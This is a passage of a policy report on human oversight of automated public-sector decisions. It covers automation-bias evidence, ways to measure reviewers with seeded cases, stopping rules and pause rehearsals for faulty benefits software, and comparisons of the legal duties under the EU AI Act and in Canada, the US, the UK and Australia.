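*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly selected families, they could consult a score that estimated the risk of a child entering foster care within two years. The teams investigated about as many families as before, but children in the families whose scores they could consult had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group.

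The teams consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of decisions, but they did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through old records, so they could concentrate on the new allegation and what had changed in the family. According to the researchers' simulations, the teams probably did better than the algorithm would have alone, though the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided. The trial shows that a score can help people make decisions, but it did not measure how often they would notice a faulty score.

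Earlier evidence on civil servants is also fairly reassuring. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found no sign that they followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made the participants unusually wary.

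Expertise explains part of the difference between these studies and the less encouraging ones. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. Expertise alone is not enough to prevent automation bias, as the radiologists' results show. Access to other evidence seems at least as important, but the studies differ in too many ways to isolate its effect.

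Whether human review improves accuracy can depend on how good the software is. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination lost accuracy where the AI was better than the people and gained accuracy where it wasn't.

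A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the software is wrong in a share *p* of cases. Reviewers correct a share *h* of its wrong outputs but also spoil a share *f* of its right ones. The error rate after review is

*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

If reviewers correct half of the software's wrong outputs and wrongly change 3 per cent of the right ones, they reduce an error rate of 20 per cent to 12.4 per cent. But if the software is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, they nearly double the error rate, to 3.9 per cent. To reduce errors in that case, they would have to wrongly change less than about 1 per cent of the right outputs.

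The formula gives every error equal weight, but an agency may not want to. If reviewers only change refusals into awards, their mistakes cost public money, while the wrongful refusals they correct might have left somebody without a home.

### Whether explanations help reviewers

The evidence on whether explanations help reviewers find errors is mostly discouraging. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites experiments in which explanations did not improve people's use of predictions, and others in which they increased trust in wrong predictions. In one experiment, showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors. The Joint Research Centre's participants saw how much gender had counted and still followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. Because every recommendation came with an explanation,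 however, the experiment cannot show what difference the explanations made.

The EDPS also cites more favourable research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people valued explanations most when the task was hard, the explanation was simple, and they had something to gain from a right answer. In those conditions, well-designed explanations could reduce automation bias.

These results may be compatible if explanations help reviewers only when they make the output easier to check. The woman's reviewer has nothing to look up if the explanation is "Income over limit", but can spot the wrong assumption if it is "April earnings of €3,250, including a €1,500 bonus counted in full". An agency can test this by giving each version to half its reviewers, including some wrong outputs in the files, and counting how many errors each half finds.

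### Ben Green's argument

Green thinks governments should stop relying on human oversight to make algorithms safe. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". All 41 depend on people being able to recognise and correct a system's mistakes.

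Green's first premise is that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Green also applies Bainbridge's point about monitoring to agencies, which buy software because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions.

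Green then argues that requiring a check that doesn't work is harmful, because it makes flawed systems look acceptable. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, it must be good enough to justify the change.

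Requiring human oversight also shifts blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face-recognition match, their chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green concludes that agencies should have to justify a high-stakes system before they use it. They would publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and is accurate and fair. If the system is to have human oversight, the agency would also need experiments showing that people can oversee it, first with members of the public and then with the officials who will do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the system. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it.

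The child-protection trial is probably the best evidence against Green's first premise, at least as a general claim. He already acknowledged the Allegheny study as an exception. But the trial also supports his conclusion, because it is the kind of test he wants and nobody could have known the result without running it.

Green's definition of human oversight covers only a person who judges a single output as it appears. Gaube and colleagues instead divide oversight among reviewers, developers and compliance staff, and judge it by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. They also distinguish detecting a system's errors from taking over when it fails, and both from outperforming it. A caseworker who is usually less accurate than the software may still be indispensable when the tax authority's data feed breaks down.

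People may also be needed for reasons other than accuracy. A claimant may want somebody to listen, and some laws require an official to weigh the circumstances. Green largely agrees, and would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly to people. He adds that even perfect reviewers could not justify a system that is unjust when it works as intended, such as one that expands surveillance. He is right, but his objection is about whether a government should use the system at all, which reviewers of individual cases cannot settle.

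A more practical objection is that testing reviewers for each of the 445 high-impact American uses would require many experiments, and public approval could add to the slow procedures Caputo warns about. Agencies could run fewer experiments by sharing results between similar systems. Evidence gathered before launch goes out of date as caseloads grow and staff change, so Green wants monitoring to continue after launch.

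Green's first premise is too broad, but his demand for evidence is still justified despite the replies. People helped when they had the caller's account, the family's history and, in the trial, colleagues to argue with. An agency whose reviewers have four minutes and only the data the software used cannot assume they will do as well.

### Measuring the reviewers

Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that organisations should assess the competence and performance of their reviewers as well as their software. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. According to the EDPS, an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That could mean the system was usually right,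 or that officers rarely questioned it.

Three invented offices show how little the override rate reveals. Each handles 10,000 cases and overrides 200 of them.

| Office | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, attentive staff | 200 | 180 | 20 | 40 |
| Poor software, inattentive staff | 1,500 | 150 | 50 | 1,400 |
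| Good software, staff who override at random to meet a target | 200 | 4 | 196 | 392 |

The last office's experience shows the risk of setting a minimum override rate. Some official guidance treats near-constant agreement between reviewers and the system as a sign that the decision is really automated. Such agreement is a good reason to investigate, but staff can easily meet an override quota without reading anything.

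Airport security uses a more direct method called Threat Image Projection. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends this as a model for keeping reviewers alert, though it gives no detection rates. Alertness is a problem because people miss targets more often when they are rare. In a laboratory study, *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

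A benefits agency can use seeded cases in the same way, by placing files with known right answers among the real ones. Suppose its reviewers handle 12,000 real cases in a month and override the software in 120 of them. The agency also adds 200 invented files in which the software's output is wrong, and the reviewers correct 120 of these, or 60 per cent. Other officials then decide the 120 overridden real cases again, without knowing the software's answer or the first reviewer's, and find that 90 of the overrides were justified.

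If reviewers catch real errors as often as seeded ones, the software made about 90/0.6 = 150 errors, and the reviewers missed 60 of them. They also introduced 30 errors, so review reduced the total from 150 to 90. That is worthwhile, but a much smaller reduction than people might expect when a human checks every case. With 200 seeded files, the catch rate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the software's true number of errors could plausibly be anywhere from 134 to 170.

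The estimate is too optimistic if the seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones. A screener who looks at a gun in a suitcase will recognize it, but the woman's suspension looked correct even to somebody who checked her earnings. The agency should therefore base its seeded cases on errors that came to light through appeals. Seeding can also change the catch rate it measures, because reviewers who see more errors may become more alert, and the rate could fall if the agency stopped seeding.

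Seeded files must never lead to a real letter or payment, and staff should know that the files exist. Managers should use the results from these files to adjust workloads and training before they consider discipline. Otherwise, reviewers may protect themselves by overriding every doubtful case.

To find out why reviewers miss errors, the agency can ask them to record their own decision before they see the software's output. Suppose they do this for 100 of the seeded files and get 80 right at first, but only 65 after seeing the software's wrong answer. The 20 initial errors suggest a lack of knowledge or evidence, which training or better files might fix. The 15 additional errors are the net effect of deferring to the software. Green cites experiments in which making a preliminary decision improved people's use of algorithms, so the method may also prevent some of the errors it measures. But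 reviewers need enough time to decide the whole case, and with four minutes their first decision would often be a guess.

A second reviewer helps most when the review is blind, because a reviewer who can see the first one's decision may simply agree with it. If two reviewers each miss 40 per cent of errors, and their mistakes are independent, only 16 per cent of errors will get past both. Blind reviewers can still make the same mistake, for instance if both rely on the same outdated guidance.

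The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. If one finds 30 errors in a batch of files, the other finds 25, and 15 are the same, the estimated total is 30 × 25/15 = 50. Together they have found 40, so about ten remain. The true number is probably higher, since some errors are hard for everybody to see.

Reviewers who correct an output should record the reason, and somebody responsible for the software should read it. Otherwise reviewers would have to catch the same mistake every day, because they can restore one tenant's allowance but usually cannot change rule 112.

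## Acting on a warning: thresholds, powers to pause and legal duties

To keep a faulty rule from harming the next tenant, someone with the power to stop the software has to hear about the fault, decide it is serious enough to act on and switch off the right function. The agency then has to handle new cases another way and repay the people it has harmed.

### What should force a decision

Warnings about the housing allowance could come from a statistical alarm, a reviewer's note, an appeal, a tenants' adviser or a lawyer working on something else. If each goes to a different team, the agency may not notice that they all concern rule 112. It therefore needs a duty officer who logs every warning on the day it arrives and gives it an owner and a deadline. The log also establishes when the agency first knew of a problem, a point on which the two main Australian reports differ.

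The agency should decide in advance which results will require a decision. Otherwise, officials can keep delaying by asking for another month of data. Delay is risky because, as the Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns, automation can produce "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period".

Suppose tenants normally win 20 per cent of their appeals against suspensions, and an alarm sounds whenever they win 16 or more in a batch of 40. At the normal success rate, each batch has about a 0.3 per cent chance of triggering the alarm. A normal month's suspensions lead to about 95 appeals, so there would be a false alarm about once in twelve years. If a fault raises the success rate to 60 per cent, as it did in May, each batch has a more than 99 per cent chance of triggering the alarm.

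Appeals take weeks, however, and some faults can be identified without statistics. If an official confirms that one suspension was wrong because of the rule itself, the software will repeat the error for every tenant in the same position, so one such case should be enough to act on.

### A sample stopping rule

| Part | Automatic suspensions under rule 112 |
|---|---|
| Triggers (any one) | Tenants win at least 16 of a batch of 40 appeals; an official confirms one suspension that an error in the rule caused; a lawyer advises, even in draft, that the suspensions are probably unlawful |
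| Decision | The Director of Payments decides within one working day and records the reasons. If the director does not decide, the duty manager stops the function |
| Early stop | The duty manager may act sooner on reasonable suspicion, and faces no discipline for a false alarm |
| What stops | New suspensions, their letters and any debts based on them. Awards, renewals and payments continue |
| Meanwhile | Caseworkers decide urgent cases by hand. The agency provisionally pays tenants whom the fault may have affected |
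| Notice | The agency tells the public and the ombudsman within two working days |
| Restart | A lawyer checks the rule, testers rerun past cases, and an official from outside the payments division signs |

If nobody decides, the function stops, so officials cannot keep it running by waiting. In Australia, the trigger for draft legal advice would have forced a decision in March 2024 on the unlawful cancellations, more than three months before the department stopped them. Managers might try to avoid the trigger by asking lawyers not to put advice in writing. Oral advice should therefore also trigger a decision, and the duty officer should log it.

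### Why penalties and payments carry opposite risks

A pause can itself do harm. Let *q* be the probability that a function is faulty, *H* the daily harm from running it if it is, and *C* the daily harm from pausing it if it isn't. Pausing does less harm on average when *qH* > (1 − *q*)*C*, which means when

*q* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

For suspensions, *C* is small. A 12-day pause after a false alarm would delay about 440 correct suspensions by an average of six days, which would cost the agency about €35,000 at €400 a month per tenant. A tenant who wrongly loses the allowance may lose their home. If running a faulty function does ten times as much harm as pausing a sound one, the agency should pause once it puts the chance of a fault at 9 per cent.

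For payments, the figures are reversed. The agency pays about 100,000 tenants, so needlessly stopping one monthly payment run would withhold €40 million from them. If a needless pause does ten times as much harm as letting a fault continue, the agency should be 91 per cent sure that there is a fault before it stops paying. Usually it should do something less drastic, such as paying everyone the last amount that staff know to be correct.

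Some people will then receive too much. If the agency later demands the money back, its own fault will leave tenants in debt. The agency should therefore promise in advance not to recover provisional payments from people who gave correct information. New applicants have no earlier amount to fall back on, so caseworkers have to decide their claims or make a standard advance payment.

Sometimes people need an override more than a pause. Australia uses a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool, to decide how much home support older people receive. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), assessors cannot change the tool's result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. Switching the tool off without a replacement would leave applicants with no decision.

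### Rehearsing a pause

In Australia, 45 cancellations went through after the order to stop them. A pause switch works only if every part of the program that can suspend a payment checks it first. The software should check immediately before each suspension, and if it cannot read the switch, it should not suspend the payment. Even then, letters may already be at the printing contractor, and overnight jobs may hold instructions from before the pause. If a software agent stops halfway through a task, it may have updated one register but not another, so staff need a list of unfinished actions to complete or reverse.

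During a pause, someone should count suspensions daily in the payment ledger, because the software's own count could miss a route to suspension that the programmers also missed.

The agency can test all this twice a year by stopping suspensions for a day without warning the payments team. Testers plant a case that would normally cause a suspension and check that no letter goes out. They also measure the time from the order until the last real suspension stops. About 37 tenants would keep their allowance for up to a day longer, which would cost less than €500. Stopping payments in a live test would be too dangerous, so staff should practise that on a copy of the system.

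A rehearsal also tests the people who take over. The staffing plan may still list 30 caseworkers who can decide cases by hand, even though half of them have retired. The agency decides about 500 claims and renewals each working day. Even if all 30 are available and each decides six a day, the backlog grows by 320 a day and reaches 3,200 within two working weeks.

### Finding and repaying people

Staff look for tenants harmed by the bonus error by running the stored inputs for every suspension since 1 April through the repaired software and checking for different results. This produces most of the list of about 340 people. It misses tenants whose employers left out the code for a bonus, and people who gave up on renewing after a wrongful suspension. A public notice can reach some of them.

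The agency should pay the arrears without waiting for applications, because it made the error and holds the records. Some tenants will also have paid late fees or borrowed money. A fixed extra sum would cover ordinary losses quickly, and people with larger losses could claim more. Staff must also correct the record at any other agency that received the "suspended" status.

A correction can leave some people worse off. For example, suppose a tenant earns €1,900 a month and receives a €1,500 bonus. The old software calculated an average of €2,400 and suspended the allowance for three months. The April guidance instead adds €125 to each of twelve months, which puts the tenant at €2,025, just above the limit, for the whole year. If the agency discovered the fault late, it would already have wrongly paid this tenant for several months. It should apply the guidance from then on and not recover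 the earlier payments, though it may need a legal power to waive debts to do so.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act's rules for the high-risk systems listed in its Annex III, such as software for assessing benefits, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Its stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more expensive than legislators had expected.

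The European Commission's *Article 14* requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice anomalies, override their output and halt them in "a safe state". Article 26, also on the Commission's site, requires "deployers" (the organisations that use a system, such as a benefits agency) to assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support.

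Public bodies must also assess the risks to fundamental rights before first using a system and update the assessment when circumstances change (European Commission's *Article 27*). The other two articles mainly concern "providers", the companies or agencies that develop a system. Providers must collect data on a system's performance throughout its life (European Commission's *Article 72*) and report serious incidents (European Commission's *Article 73*). An agency that develops a model for its own use has both sets of duties.

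| Step | Legal duty | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a warning | Provider and agency monitor the system (Articles 72 and 26) | No duty to compare decisions with benefits law |
| Reach a threshold | Agency suspends use if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or rights (26) | No numbers |
| Choose who stops it | Overseers have authority (26) and the means to intervene (14) | No named official or deadline |
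| Stop it | "Stop" button or similar procedure (14) | No rehearsals |
| Handle cases meanwhile | Agency plans measures in case risks materialise (27) | No required fallback |
| Correct and repay | Provider investigates serious incidents and takes corrective action (73); agency plans for complaints (27) | No duty to find and repay everyone |

The duty to suspend is strong because inconvenience does not excuse an agency from stopping. But Article 26 does not distinguish software that imposes penalties from software that pays people, and Article 14 does not define a safe state for a benefit. An agency could fill both gaps in its rights assessment, which must already describe what it will do if a risk materialises, by adding a stopping rule and a plan to keep paying benefits.

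Monitoring under Article 72 checks whether a system continues to meet the AI Act's technical requirements. A system could meet all of them even if the agency using it applied an outdated income limit. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems, but this duty does not clearly cover an ordinary database that contains wrong information. In 2026, legislators dropped a plan for a binding monitoring template. The Commission must instead publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply.

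The agency must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the agency takes over its duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. Providers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, but only 10 if somebody has died and two for a "widespread infringement". The authority must act within seven days of a report.

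These deadlines depend on someone recognising an incident. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) counts breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights as serious incidents. A wrongful refusal under a national housing Act is not automatically such a breach. An infringement is "widespread" only if it affects people in several member states, so a fault that affected every claimant in one country would normally fall under the 15-day limit. It is also unclear whose awareness counts when, as in Australia, IT staff know about an error long before their colleagues discover its effects.

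### Software that only follows written rules

The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer "how to generate outputs" from its input, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*. Under the Commission's guidelines on that definition, purely rule-based software generally falls outside the Act.

The EU's AI Act does not cover software that only follows written rules, which includes much of the software behind known failures. Australia's job-seeker penalties, Robodebt's income averaging and Spain's BOSCO all worked this way. An EU agency with similar software would have no duty under the Act to assess the software's effect on rights, build a stop button or report an incident. It would still have to obey administrative law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing whatever technique is used, but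 neither would require it to practise pausing the software.

The duty to stop an automated system should depend on what its decisions can do to a person, whether it runs on written rules or a language model. An expert can read a rule but not a model's weights, which is a reasonable argument for treating the two differently, but that argument is much weaker for 370 rules that nobody has mapped. A law limited to AI also encourages agencies to describe their software as something else.

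### Rules in four other countries

Canada's directive covers fixed rules as well as AI, apart from simple calculations and criteria. It ties further duties to the impact level each system receives in its assessment. At the two highest levels, departments need contingency plans or backup systems in case the software is unavailable. This requirement is closer to a fallback than anything in the five EU articles, but it does not specify when a department should take the software offline.

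The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* discusses periodic review and contingency planning among the directive's challenges and risks. The Secretariat's 2024 overview, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, proposed further changes, and an amended directive followed in June 2025. Outsiders can partly check compliance by looking for a department's published assessment, but its existence does not prove that anyone has tested the contingency plan.

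*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House memorandum also known as M-25-21, sets rules for American federal agencies. It requires testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight and, when appropriate, appeals for "high-impact" AI. An agency must "safely discontinue" a use that does not follow these practices. A system can count as high-impact even if a person makes the final decision, so an agency cannot escape the rules by adding a reviewer who has no time to review.

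The memorandum excludes software that follows only rules written by people. It exempts small pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. The deadline for documenting compliance passed in April 2026. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that several agencies describe in their AI strategies how they are implementing the practices. These strategies are weak evidence of compliance, and no government-wide audit appears to be public. Members of the public cannot enforce the memorandum because it gives them no rights.

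In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. Ministers can further specify what counts as meaningful, and courts have had little time to decide whether, for example, a four-minute check does. The relevant rules, in force since February 2026, permit most solely automated decisions, which earlier law generally prohibited, but keep tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. People must be able to learn about a significant automated decision, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act also covers decisions made by written rules, but its safeguards protect people one decision at a time and do not require an agency to stop a faulty system.

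Australia has no general law on automated government decisions yet. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* found 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise such decisions, with uneven safeguards. The department's consultation on common rules ended in January 2025 (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). The separate Digital Protections Framework for employment services is still a draft.

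Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would make human oversight and override mandatory for high-risk decisions and create a fast right to review. The bill was still before parliament at the last recorded stage, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

From 10 December 2026, a narrower Australian duty will require organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions with significant effects. The duty can cover ordinary software, even where a person makes the final decision, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. It will give people more information about such systems but will not give anyone a new power to stop them.

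| | Covers written rules? | Duty to stop a faulty system? | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Generally no | Yes, if it may endanger health, safety or rights | Starts in December 2027 for benefits software |
| Canada | Yes, with exceptions | No general threshold; backup plans at higher levels | In force |
| United States | No | Yes, if it does not follow minimum practices | In force; deadline has passed |
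| United Kingdom | Yes, if solely automated | No | In force |
| Australia | Planned rules probably will | No general duty | Framework in development |

### Auditors, ombudsmen, courts and regulators

An agency may be slow to admit that it should stop using a system it built. Outside overseers can push it to act, but they differ in what they can see, how fast they work and what they can order. Internal auditors are only partly independent, because they are separate from the payments team but work for the same agency head.

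| Overseer | Access | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Code, data and staff at any time | Days or weeks | Advises the agency's head |
| Ombudsman | Can usually demand documents and question officials | Months | Recommends and publishes |
| Court | Evidence in the case before it | Often years; days for an urgent order | Can make binding orders |
| Independent regulator | Can usually demand documents and inspect | Days in an emergency, otherwise months | Can often order changes or a halt |

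The Australian aged-care dispute shows the limits of an ombudsman. By Chaney's account, the algorithm's decisions were final for most of a year while complaints accumulated. She says it took a "Senate revolt" to get a fix, which covered only "clearly incorrect" cases. She sponsors a rival solution, so she has reason to stress the fix's limits. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, but could only recommend an override. The government expected a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that in November a Senate committee called for immediate legislation.

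Courts have more power but often act late. South Africa's High Court struck down the automated checks on a social grant in early 2025, and the government's appeal was still undecided almost two years later. But a lawsuit can have an effect before judgment, as the Federal Court case over Robodebt did.

Regulators have the best combination of access and power, at least on paper. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can temporarily ban an agency from processing personal data, whether the agency's system follows written rules or uses AI. But an authority with few staff will rarely notice a fault by itself, so it depends on complaints and the agency's own reports. The 2026 changes to the AI Act direct equality bodies and other rights authorities to request AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. That regulator must respond without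 undue delay, and the rights bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws, but the extra step could still slow an investigation.

An ombudsman with the power to order a 30-day pause of a penalty, unless a court lifts the pause sooner, would fill the most serious gap. The same power over payments would be dangerous, so in those cases the ombudsman should instead be able to order provisional payments or a human override.

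### The cost of delay

Heavy legal duties can keep useful software from people who need it. Suppose a new system would cut the wait for a housing allowance from eight weeks to four. If legal paperwork delayed its launch by six months, about 63,000 claims and renewals would each take four weeks longer than necessary, and some applicants would fall behind with their rent. Vought makes a broader version of this argument and tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". The European Union gave compliance costs as a reason for postponing its rules.

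The objection is strongest against long documents that an agency must finish before launch and that nobody reads afterwards. It is much weaker against a pause switch, a named duty manager and a monthly sample of decisions, which an agency can set up while programmers build the software. Missing technical standards are a fair reason to give companies more time, but an agency does not need a European standard to decide who may stop its letters. It can also launch in stages, letting the software approve clear cases at once while caseworkers handle every refusal. Most applicants would get the faster service, and a faulty rule could not refuse anyone automatically.

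Weak controls also cause delays. Australia's employment department stopped its unlawful cancellations in July 2024 and does not expect to restore its remaining paused powers until early 2027. It will have been unable to use a power that Parliament gave it for about two and a half years, largely because it could not show that its software and procedures followed the law.
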